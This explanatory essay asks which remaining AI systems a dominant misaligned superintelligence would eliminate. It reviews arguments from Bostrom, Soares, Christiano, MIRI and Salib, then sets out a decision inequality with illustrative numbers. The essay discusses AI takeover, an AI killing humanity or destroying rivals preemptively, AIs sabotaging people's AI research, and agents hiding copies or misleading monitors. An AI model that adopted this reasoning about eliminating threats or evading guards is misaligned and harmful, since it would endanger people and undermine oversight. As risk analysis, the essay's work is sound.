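# Which AI systems a dominant superintelligence would regard as threats worth eliminating

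## The question and the four kinds of system it concerns

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. None exists yet, but writers on AI risk have long argued about what one would do if it took control of the world in pursuit of goals its makers never intended. Much of that argument concerns the fate of people, but other AI systems would also still exist after the takeover. Suppose five remain: a chess engine, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a chatbot with no access to tools or the internet, a small language model downloaded to a laptop, and an agent running on a model slightly behind the best. Which of these would the superintelligence bother to destroy?

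Nobody can run the experiment, so all the evidence is indirect, and it is hard to weigh without fairly exact terms.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and agency

In his late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every area, and he counts social skills and general wisdom among those areas as well as scientific creativity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) requires the ability to do any cognitive work at far beyond human level. These differences matter little here because all three definitions require broad ability. A machine that outclassed everyone at mathematics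 but could not guess what a hostile engineer would do next would not meet any of them, and it would probably be bad at holding on to power. A *dominant* superintelligence must also be one that no other actor can currently overpower.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *misalignment* as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions count depends on the context. For a superintelligence, the natural standard is its makers' intentions, so a misaligned one pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. This definition allows those goals to be almost anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want, a claim he named the orthogonality thesis.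 His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

For a superintelligence, a "threat" is any system whose continued existence it expects would leave it achieving less of its goals. It need not feel rivalry, resentment or fear, and Bostrom warned against reading such human motives into artificial minds. Even a machine whose goal is to count sand could regard another system as a threat in this sense.

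*Agency* separates the last of the five systems from the chatbot. An AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues write in the *Singapore Consensus* that agents, unlike earlier generative models, "can act". Agency comes in degrees. A program that books a flight after its user approves each click has less of it than one that runs a company's servers over a weekend.

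### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The usual definition of "control of the world" comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could endanger it or thwart its plans. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

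Under this definition, a singleton can coexist with other agents. Bostrom allows for one that contains an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, and for one that is a machine enforcing a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants can hardly detect it. A singleton must be able to stop threats, but the definition doesn't specify whether it does so by destroying everything that might become a threat.

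In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, participants applied the idea to historical cases. One cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. The same participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the atomic bomb. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion in 1941 and 1942.

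The Soviet example shows the difference between doing terrible damage and ending the contest. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes that difference part of the concept, since domination may require an agent to be invulnerable to future attacks as well as existing ones. The entry also says the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

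Weak AI systems become relevant when we consider future attacks. An AI is dominant if nobody can overpower it at present, but to be a singleton in Bostrom's full sense it must also be able to prevent challenges from opponents that do not exist yet. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security, and that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. It is much less clear how much of the work of preventing challenges would consist of dealing with leftover software.

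### The four kinds of system

*Narrow tools* do only one kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report* of Bengio and colleagues gives as examples ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. Narrow tools can be extremely strong. According to a member of Grace's reading group, the chess engine Stockfish 5 beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky 3.5 to 0.5, even though he had help from an older engine. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules in the cell.

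*Non-agentic models* are general-purpose, unlike narrow tools, but they only answer questions or make predictions. The simplest example is a chatbot without tools, which responds to each message with text and then does nothing until the next one. The *Singapore Consensus* includes using non-agentic AI as a safer guardrail for agents among its research priorities.

*Small open-weight models* are defined by their size and by who can get them. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They set the strength of the connections in its neural network, and anyone who has them and the program that runs them has the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts its weights online for anyone to download, run and alter. Mistral Small 3.1, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2025, has about 24 billion weights, few enough for a well-equipped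 laptop to run the model in compressed form. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them, so the model exists as an unknown number of files in unknown places. Open-weight models can also be large, and in July 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best of them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

*Agentic systems* plan and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. They create files, take actions on websites and hand parts of a job to other agents. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, from 2025, and OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history in early 2026.

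One system can carry several of these labels because they describe different properties. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, "agentic" whether it acts, and "open-weight" who can obtain it. The *Singapore Consensus* excludes self-driving cars from its scope because they are narrow, yet they act on the physical world. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its open-weight model Kimi K2 in 2025 under the title "Open Agentic Intelligence". With roughly a trillion weights, the model is far too big for a laptop.

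The categories overlap most awkwardly for the small model on the laptop. In a chat window it is non-agentic, but its owner can add *scaffolding*, software that passes the model's outputs to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back in and repeats the cycle. The same weights are then part of an agent, perhaps a clumsy one. Cutting a system off from the internet or its machine's files, known as *sandboxing*, partly reverses this. Agency therefore depends more on the model, software and permissions together than on the weights alone. A superintelligence would have to look at the computer the model runs on and the person using it to tell what kind of system it had found.

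### Three ways to be a threat

A *rival* is a system that could already contest the superintelligence's control or take a real share of its resources. Whether a system qualifies depends on how capable the superintelligence is. *Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of the reading group, summarises six abilities that Bostrom considers especially important for an AI trying to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Each counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Today's most worrying agents look modest by that standard. Anthropic has reported that attackers misused its model in 2025 for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. Such attacks are serious for an ordinary company's security team, but they are little evidence of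 how an agent would fare against an AI that is better at hacking than everyone else on Earth combined. If one AI is dominant, then by definition none of the five remaining systems could beat it, though one might still do serious damage before it lost.

A system might instead become a rival later, if someone scales it up, retrains it or connects it to better tools, or if it improves itself. Its present strength is a poor guide to whether this will happen. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* notes that an AI with strong skills in AI research might use them to build skills it lacked, such as social ones. A program that was good at AI research but otherwise unimpressive could therefore come closer to being a rival than a chess engine that no human can beat. A system's *conversion chance* is the probability that it ends up as a rival by some such route if left alone.

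A system might also help somebody build a rival without changing itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip designs layouts for computer chips and has contributed to several generations of Google's AI processors. It will never have goals or move on its own, but it would be useful to a team that needs better AI hardware. A language model can serve as the teacher in *distillation*, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's outputs. The builders could be people or other AIs. Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* makes a similar argument about humanity, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The danger from tools depends heavily on who is left to use them, because a chip-layout program is useless in a world without engineers, agents or factories.

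A *potential rival* is any system that cannot fight now but could become a rival or help produce one. All five leftover systems might fit this description to some degree, so the label alone does little to identify which ones a dominant superintelligence would consider worth eliminating.

### What the question takes for granted

The scenario assumes that the superintelligence has already secured control. Before then, its reasons for eliminating other systems would be different. In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI at war with others of similar strength may need to grow fast and seize resources, because a lead of a few days could win it a much larger share of everything. Those few days would hardly matter to an AI with no opponents. Christiano was writing about the danger to people, but his argument also applies to other AI systems. An AI in the middle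 of such a war might take over the data centre running a near-frontier agent just for the computing power, without considering what the agent could become. It might also want weaker systems as allies.

The scenario also assumes that the superintelligence's goals reach far into the future. Bostrom starts from a similar premise in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argues that an agent whose goal extends some way ahead has reason to preserve itself, because it is more likely to succeed if it still exists later. An AI that cared only about finishing one calculation by this evening would have no reason to care what a laptop model might become over ten years.

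Finally, the superintelligence has no built-in concern for other minds. Bostrom holds that an artificial mind need not place any intrinsic value on the things people care about. Soares and Christiano disagree about how likely such complete indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, while Christiano sees many plausible ways for a mind to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. The disagreement matters because, when leaving a system alone takes almost no resources, a very faint preference is enough to decide whether the superintelligence does so. That preference could also favour elimination, since an AI might mildly dislike having others around. Concern for other minds would protect the chess engine only if the superintelligence counted it as a mind.

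## The written arguments for and against eliminating potential rivals

Most writing about whom a dominant superintelligence would destroy concerns humans. Other AI systems come up in passing, usually as competitors of roughly equal strength, and hardly anyone discusses chess engines or models that run on a laptop. The arguments about humans are still useful here because one of them depends on what humans might build.

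### The argument from a second superintelligence

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them anyway, for two reasons. The first is that the living world contains energy and the Sun contains far more, and an indifferent AI has no reason to leave either unused. The second is that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked, which would matter even if they had nothing worth taking. People alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but the next could in principle be a problem for it. The AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people built next, but Soares thinks it would probably be easier to take people apart for their materials, and better to do so early.

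In a footnote, Soares considers the alternative of letting people live and monitoring them. The monitoring would have to detect and shut down every attempt to build a competing superintelligence, while people tried to subvert it. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and says disassembly sounds "much easier", though he doesn't estimate how much effort either option would take.

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same reasoning. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, reviewed it. The essay argues that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that if the first has "an easy way to eliminate all rivals" for good, it will probably take it.

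Yudkowsky and Soares also published a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement leaves the AI's motive for wiping people out to the book itself. The supplement's page *Resources for Chapter 5* lists two central points, neither about rivals: people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Another page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, mentions a single AI dominating "potential competitors", but these are other smarter-than-human AIs of comparable ability.

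### Which premises carry over to software

Soares does not apply his argument to weak AI systems. Applying it to them is therefore an inference, and some of his premises carry over better than others.

His argument applies only to something that could build another superintelligence. Humanity qualifies because it has just built one, but a chess engine designs nothing. MIRI's essay uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example of goal-directed behaviour, since it pursues a win relentlessly and changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes. The essay adds that such behaviour can't be sufficient for superintelligence, or Stockfish would be superintelligent. However long it was left alone, Stockfish would do nothing until someone made a move, and a protein-structure program would likewise do nothing until someone gave it an input. A chatbot could explain how to train a larger model, but only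 if someone asked, and someone else would have to do the training. Among the leftover systems, only an agent that can write code, obtain computers and start training runs could build a superintelligence itself.

The footnote's argument also assumes that whatever is being monitored will resist. Monitoring people takes a lot of resources partly because they notice it and try to evade it. A model stored on a disk does neither, so its guards have to worry about the people and agents who might run it, not the model itself. An agent that was already running might behave more like the humans Soares describes, by hiding copies of itself or misleading its monitors.

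Soares also claims that destruction is easier than monitoring. The two tasks are clearly different when the targets are people, but they overlap for small open-weight models. To destroy every copy, a superintelligence would have to search every laptop, phone and backup drive, and keep searching to be confident that it had found the last one. This would require most of the same pervasive monitoring. Alternatively, it could destroy or take control of the computers, and any surviving files would then hardly matter. An agent that needs a data centre would be easy both to destroy and to monitor, because data centres are few and conspicuous.

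Whether the AI has reason to eliminate software tools depends partly on what happens to people. If Soares is right and the AI kills everyone, the leftover tools will sit idle unless other agents remain, so the AI has less need to delete them. If people survive under guard, however, the tools would add to what those people could do, and deleting the more useful ones might be an easy precaution.

A superintelligence might destroy AI systems that it didn't regard as threats. MIRI lists resource extraction and the spread of the AI's own infrastructure separately from competition for control. Even with no war left to fight, a superintelligence might want a data centre's chips, whatever was running on them. If it were converting the Earth's surface into something else, it would destroy laptops too. Soares's resource argument therefore bears only on whether a system would survive, not on whether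 a superintelligence would regard it as a threat.

### What a weak system could do without opposition

Bostrom offers a reason to take even fairly weak systems seriously. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, a set of capabilities exceeds his *wise-singleton sustainability threshold* if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. Here, "wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks (risks of extinction or other permanent ruin), and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents.

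Bostrom thinks this threshold is low enough that human intelligence would clear it, as would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. Such limited abilities could be enough because an agent that has no external or internal conflicts and avoids destroying itself can work slowly. It can spend centuries on a problem that a superintelligence would solve in an afternoon, and it can use the skills it has to acquire others. It could eventually gain the matter and energy that might be reachable by colonising space, which *Superintelligence 8* estimates would be enough for at least 10^85 computational operations.

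On this view, many unimpressive systems are potential rivals in principle. A modest general-purpose agent might already exceed the threshold, or might after some improvement. A chess engine almost certainly does not, since no amount of time turns skill at chess into skill at mining or rocketry. The difference seems to be whether a system has at least one ability that can produce others, and AI research is the clearest example. This reading goes a step beyond Bostrom, who was not classifying the software that remains after one system becomes dominant.

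The threshold may also be higher than Bostrom thinks. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He points out that most of the growth in brain size and complexity happened before the final step to humans, and that this earlier growth brought no spectacular increase in power. Bostrom compares the relation between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if it were more like that between an elephant and a mouse. If Davis is right, fewer weak systems could become formidable, but it would also be harder for any AI to become dominant through intelligence alone.

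Even a low threshold would not settle whether a dominant superintelligence should destroy the systems above it. The definition assumes that a system has no opponents, so it is a poor guide to what the system could do against a superintelligence stronger than everything else combined. Humanity exceeds the threshold by Bostrom's reckoning and has still lost control of the world in this scenario.

The low threshold does show what the superintelligence risks if it ever fails to oppose a weaker agent. A modest agent that reached an unwatched region, such as a distant asteroid, would have nearly the freedom that Bostrom's definition assumes, for as long as it went undetected. The superintelligence could prevent this by destroying every candidate or by making sure that every candidate always faced opposition. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

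### The price of leaving potential rivals alone

Christiano objected to Soares that an AI would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep itself safe from people. In the comments under Soares's essay, he guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on safety and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. For comparison, he put a trillionth of present human resources at about $100 a year.

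He guessed these figures rather than deriving them. If they are roughly right, though, even a faint preference for or against keeping people would decide the outcome. Christiano noted that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

He made an exception for weaker AIs in the middle of a takeover, which might find it hard to rule out a threat from people without killing them. His claim that an AI could keep itself safe with little effort applies to one that has already won.

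Another commenter, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, responded to the footnote about monitoring by arguing that an AI society could keep several superintelligent AI police for every living person. They would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies use, let alone compared with a trillionth of all resources. The police would be copies of "the same impregnable AI+robotic capabilities" that the society used everywhere else, and they could also help to run a human habitat.

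The arithmetic is easy to adapt to software, which neither reply discusses. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10^26 watts, so a laptop drawing 50 watts would use about one part in 10^25 of its output. If the superintelligence gave the laptop a guard that needed a million times as much power, the guard would use about one part in 10^19, far less than Christiano's trillionth.

Guarding potential rivals would take a larger share of the superintelligence's resources early on, when it controls the Earth but not yet the Sun. A million laptops with guards of that size would use more than ten times the electricity the world now generates. A sensible superintelligence would use much smaller guards, but the example shows how much the relative burden depends on the size of its economy. Its best opportunity or strongest temptation to delete potential rivals might come soon after the takeover.

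Anyone can also copy a model file in minutes, while a person takes about twenty years to grow up, so a plan that assigned police to each copy could soon fall behind. But the copies can't run without processors. The superintelligence could ignore the files and guard the computers, especially the large clusters needed to train a stronger system.

Soares replied to Christiano that he hadn't thought about the issue much and had meant only to collect the basic arguments. He didn't expect long fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. In that case, he expected it to build an optimised facsimile of humanity, which he did not count as sparing anyone. He also insisted that his essay was only about an utterly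 indifferent AI. The commenter with the police proposal objected that an indifferent AI would still have other reasons to spare people, such as their value for trade or science, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond.

The book's supplement extends the point about facsimiles in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, arguing that an AI's preferences would interact. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them too, just as conservation-minded people might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature. Software would be particularly easy to edit. A superintelligence with some faint attachment to a language model could retrain it until it was useless for AI research, or keep one copy in storage where nobody could run it. None of these writers considers such an outcome, between elimination and being left alone, for AI systems, but it might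 take fewer resources than either thorough destruction or permanent surveillance.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion fortune, and expects Arnault would refuse.

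This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that something is worth doing because it takes few resources. It does much less to show that the AI would hunt down the laptop model, because hunting takes resources too. A completely indifferent superintelligence would compare the resources needed to destroy a system with the resources needed to guard it and the risk that would remain, a comparison that can be written as a simple inequality. Soares's footnote and the police reply are rival guesses about the quantities in it.

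### Fear of more capable systems

One published argument concerns how AIs would regard other AIs. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that the standard case for thinking a capable, misaligned AI would endanger people also applies to any agent facing a more capable one, including an AI deciding whether to build its own successor. He uses "fear" as a metaphor, meaning that such an AI would act as if it were afraid.

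In Salib's example, a paperclip-making AI creates a stronger AI to collect steel for it, and the new AI begins to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Giving both AIs the same goal may not help, because they would still compete for metal if each got credit only for the paperclips it made itself. Even giving them a single shared objective might fail, because an AI can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with success during training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

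The argument mostly weighs against eliminating systems weaker than the superintelligence. In Salib's account, danger increases with capability, so a superintelligence would have little to fear from a laptop model as it stands, but it would have reason to fear a stronger system that someone might make from that model. This supports concern about how likely weak models are to be turned into stronger ones more than it supports general hostility to other AIs.

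One of Salib's steps does give the stronger AI a reason to strike. If the weaker AI discovered that the stronger AI it had built had different goals, it might try to destroy it. The stronger AI would anticipate this and would therefore "have good reason to preemptively destroy" its maker. The weaker AI here understands the conflict, can act on it and is strong enough to have built its opponent. Applying this step to the leftover systems is an inference, and only the near-frontier agent seems to fit, since a system like a chess engine can't understand the conflict or act on it.

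If Salib is right, an agent might be less likely to turn itself into a rival. He thinks seeing the risk in a more capable AI is probably easier than building one, and that aligning it with one's own goals is probably harder still. An agent able to build a stronger system would then usually see the danger before it knew how to remove it, and would hold back. This could somewhat reassure a superintelligence about such agents, but less about tools that lack any idea of their own goals, because those tools would have no reason to hold back. Salib warns in a footnote that people might use such narrow systems to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger.

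The same reasoning complicates the proposal for AI police. Salib notes that even an exact copy of an AI can be a competitor if its goals refer to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". A guard strong enough to stop a rival superintelligence might also be a potential rival, and a far more formidable one than a language model on a laptop. Guarding takes little effort only if the dominant AI can trust its guards. Salib expects superhuman AIs to solve alignment before people do, which would make that trust possible. Without a solution, a superintelligence might prefer a short campaign of destruction to a permanent police force, although it would need trustworthy helpers for the campaign too.

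Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to sabotage people's efforts to improve AI by spoiling their data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or producing illusory results. AIs would have a motive that people lack, since people tend to stop running old models once better ones exist. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar suggestion while discussing fast16, malicious software designed to degrade certain kinds of scientific work. He wrote that a superintelligence could consider "AI non-proliferation" just as important as nuclear states consider nuclear non-proliferation. Such a superintelligence would target the capacity to build stronger systems and might leave existing weak ones alone.

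An essay under the pseudonym A. Nobody describes a more violent scenario, in which the first visible sign of a superintelligent AI at war is the sudden, unexplained failure of other highly advanced AI systems. The essay is about conflict between near-equals, but the attacker strikes before its rival can become a threat, so the same reasoning could in principle apply to weaker systems. That would be an inference from the essay, and a model running on a laptop is much further from becoming a threat than the advanced systems it describes.

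### Arguments for coexistence

Some writers expect powerful AIs with conflicting goals to coexist. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that several AIs might compete for a long time without any being able to destroy or control the others. Wu thinks there need not be a fixed level of capability at which an AI becomes dominant, because dominance depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. The rivals also only have to become strong enough to resist, which usually takes less time than becoming strong enough to rule. The United States, for example, had the atomic bomb first but did not gain control of the world.

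Wu's stand-off excludes a dominant superintelligence by definition, so it is an argument that one might never arise. If one did, the stand-off would not protect weak systems, since they could not resist. Wu also notes that a leading AI might not know about competitors developing in secret, which he takes as a reason to expect many powerful AIs. But the same possibility could make a dominant AI suspicious, even of weak systems. It might worry more about a small model on an unknown computer than about a much better one in a data centre it already controlled.

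The book's supplement describes how AIs of comparable ability might avoid conflict. They could inspect one another's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. The bargaining theory of war likewise explains peace between parties that can hurt each other. According to the supplement, the AIs would leave people out of such deals because people could not put up much resistance or tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. By the same reasoning, they would also leave out a model small enough to run on a laptop.

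However, a system is not a target just because it is too weak for a treaty. Inspection might even help it. If a superintelligence could read a small model's weights well enough to predict how it would behave in any software built around it, the superintelligence would know which models needed guarding. It would still have to watch for people who might retrain them.

A broader case for coexistence comes from biology. Species of very unequal power mostly cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another, and some writers expect misaligned AIs to treat people the same way. People could probably exterminate jellyfish with enough effort, but swimmers find it easier to go somewhere else. Greater capability would make both extermination and avoidance easier, so we can't tell from an AI's power alone which it would choose.

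That last point seems right, and it applies to AI systems as much as to people. The biological examples are less reassuring. Human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, and a language model, unlike a jellyfish, might become a competitor for control of the planet if given more hardware. The comparison therefore fits the chess engine, which will never be anything else, much better than the agent.

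## A decision model for where the threshold falls

Whether a language model's chance of becoming a rival justifies destroying it depends on how large that chance is and how much trouble destroying it would be. A short inequality can express this comparison. Its numbers are assumed for illustration, with no measurements behind them, but it shows which quantities matter and how much each would have to change to alter the answer.

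### The inequality

Let *p* be a system's conversion chance, *L* the loss if it does become a rival, and *K* the full cost of destroying it first. K includes the effort of finding and deleting the system, any use the superintelligence could have made of it, and the risk that the attack provokes resistance. L and K need a common unit, and the natural one is the share of its goals that the superintelligence expects to lose. Leaving the system alone then has an expected loss of p × L, so destruction is worthwhile when

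*pL > K*, or equivalently *p > K/L*.

The ratio K/L is the elimination threshold.

The same rule has a long history in weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes someone who can pay C to protect against bad weather or do nothing and lose L if it comes. Protection costs C every time, while doing nothing costs, on average, L multiplied by the probability of bad weather, so the person should act when that probability exceeds C/L. Richardson cites earlier studies that put the ratio at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A superintelligence's ratio could be many orders of magnitude lower, because it might have the whole future to lose and need very little effort to delete a file. It could therefore have reason to act on threats that people would judge too unlikely to bother with.

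Richardson's basic model also assumes a user who cares only about average expense over many occasions, but a superintelligence might lose control only once. Stephenson, who used the same ratio in 2025 to study warnings of extreme hazards, calculated the variance of the total loss as well as its average. Measuring L in goals achieved rather than energy or money mostly solves this problem, because a superintelligence that regarded total defeat as much worse than two half-defeats would have a larger L for total defeat.

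### Adding guards

So far the only alternative to destruction is doing nothing. Suppose instead that the superintelligence guards the systems it leaves in existence, and that guarding multiplies every conversion chance by a factor *e*, somewhere between 0 and 1. A guarded system has an expected loss of epL, and destroying it is worthwhile only when

*p > K/(eL)*.

Guards that stop 999 conversions in every thousand have an e of 0.001, and they raise the threshold a thousandfold.

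Guarding a system for as long as necessary also takes resources, *g*, so the superintelligence has to compare pL for ignoring the system, g + epL for guarding it and K for destroying it. It should then ignore systems with a conversion chance below about g/L, destroy those above (K − g)/(eL), and guard those in between. Guarding can be the best choice only if g is less than K(1 − e), which for good guards roughly means that guarding takes fewer resources than destroying. Soares's remark that disassembling people sounds easier than monitoring them amounts to a guess that g exceeds K, while the commenter who proposed AI police was guessing that g is close to zero.

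### A worked example

Here L is 1, meaning a successful rival would take everything the superintelligence could otherwise have achieved. K is 10^-12, about the share of resources Christiano had in mind when he wrote about safety from people. The value of g is zero, as if the superintelligence already had guards for some other reason, such as watching human survivors. The conversion chances in the table are guesses.

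| System | Assumed p | Control secure, no guards (threshold 10^-12) | Control secure, guards with e = 10^-9 (threshold 10^-3) | Control not yet secure, K = 10^-3 (threshold 10^-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10^-15 | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| Non-agentic model | 10^-6 | Destroy | Spare | Spare |
| Small open-weight model | 10^-5 | Destroy | Spare | Spare |
| Near-frontier agent | 10^-2 | Destroy | Destroy | Destroy |

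Without guards, the superintelligence destroys everything except the chess engine, because even a one-in-a-million chance is a million times the threshold. With guards, the threshold rises to 10^-3 and only the agent exceeds it.

The last column describes an AI that is still trying to gain control. Attacking other systems might expose it, and if exposure would ruin its plans, K could easily be as high as 10^-3. In that case, only the agent is worth the risk of attacking, even with no guards. With these numbers, the threshold starts high, drops by nine orders of magnitude when the AI wins, and rises again once its guards are working. It returns to its starting value only because of the numbers in the example. The weaker systems are in the most danger after the AI wins and before it has reliable guards.

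That period might have to be very short for them to survive it. Suppose the non-agentic model's chance of conversion accumulates evenly over ten years. The part that accumulates before the guards arrive has to stay below 10^-12, a millionth of the total, and a millionth of ten years is about five minutes. But the chance probably wouldn't accumulate evenly. Anyone trying to turn a chatbot into a rival would need time to obtain computers and train something on them, so almost all the danger would come later. A superintelligence that expected to have its guards ready within a week might therefore lose very little by waiting.

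The example also assumes that the guards miss only one conversion in a billion (e = 10^-9). If they missed one in a thousand, the threshold would be 10^-9, and the superintelligence would still destroy the non-agentic model and the small open-weight model. It would spare the non-agentic model only if e were below 10^-6, the small open-weight model only if e were below 10^-7, and the agent only if e were below 10^-10. Christiano's side of the argument therefore depends on guards that are reliable and use few resources.

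The table's least realistic assumption is that every system has the same K. Searching for every copy of an open-weight model would take far more work than deleting a chatbot from one company's data centre. If the search raised K to 10^-4 for the small open-weight model, the superintelligence would spare it even without guards, but would still destroy the non-agentic model, which is less dangerous. The order in which systems become worth destroying depends on p divided by K, so a system may survive only because it is hard to find.

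### Copies, shared inputs and tiny probabilities

Suppose a million copies of the small model exist, with a combined conversion chance of 10^-5. Deleting one copy removes far less than a millionth of the danger, because anyone who wanted to build on the model would use one of the other 999,999. Deleting half of them doesn't help much either. Nearly all the benefit comes from deleting the last few copies, which are also likely to be the hardest to find. For a widely copied model, p and K therefore have to describe all the copies together, and the choice is between destroying all of them and leaving them alone.

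The relevant class may be wider than one model. If builders could switch to another model of similar ability, destroying every copy of the first would only inconvenience them. The inequality should therefore use the drop in the overall chance of a rival if the whole class disappeared, which might be close to zero for one of many interchangeable small models. Applying it requires choosing whether the class is one model, all models that fit on a laptop, or every program that could help with AI research. Widening the class raises both K and the reduction in danger.

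Seizing or closing the large data centres would avoid this problem, because it would lower every conversion chance at once, including those of models nobody had thought to list. If it divided each chance by 10^8, the agent's would be 10^-10, the small open-weight model's 10^-13 and the non-agentic model's 10^-14. With K at 10^-12, only the agent would still be worth destroying, even without any other guards. Closing the data centres would do less to prevent conversions that needed little computing, such as a capable agent gaining access to better tools.

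The conversion chances are very unreliable at the low end. A probability of 10^-15 is too small to establish by watching chess engines, so even a superintelligence would have to derive it from its understanding of what the program is, and that understanding could be mistaken. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that a file labelled as a chess engine conceals a copy of the near-frontier agent. That possibility alone contributes 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-11, which is ten thousand times the figure in the table and above the unguarded threshold. The superintelligence would then destroy the chess engine too. With guards, it would still spare the engine, because 10^-11 is far below the guarded threshold of 10^-3.

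The ranking is more reliable than the figures, because the estimates would have to be wrong by thirteen orders of magnitude, relative to each other, to put the chess engine above the agent. The two systems in the middle differ by only a factor of ten, so a modest error could reverse their order. Measurements of how people convert and improve existing models could also help most with these two.

### How much there is to lose

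Setting L at 1 assumes that the superintelligence cares as much about the distant future as about tomorrow, and that a rival would take everything. Relaxing either assumption lowers L and raises the threshold.

Suppose the superintelligence discounts the future at 1% a year, so that a loss next year matters 1% less than the same loss now. A rival that took over after a thousand years would then destroy only about a twenty-thousandth of what the superintelligence values. With K at 10^-12 and no guards, the threshold would rise to about 2 × 10^-8, and the non-agentic model would still exceed it. If the rival took two thousand years to arrive, the threshold would be about 4 × 10^-4, and only the agent would exceed it. Discounting gives the most protection to systems that would take a long time to become dangerous. An AI with even a mild preference for the present would hardly worry about Bostrom's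 wise singleton, which might spend centuries acquiring the skills it lacks, but it would worry about a system that could become a rival within a year almost as much as it would without discounting.

In the extreme case of an AI that cares only about this evening's calculation, L is zero for everything that happens afterwards.

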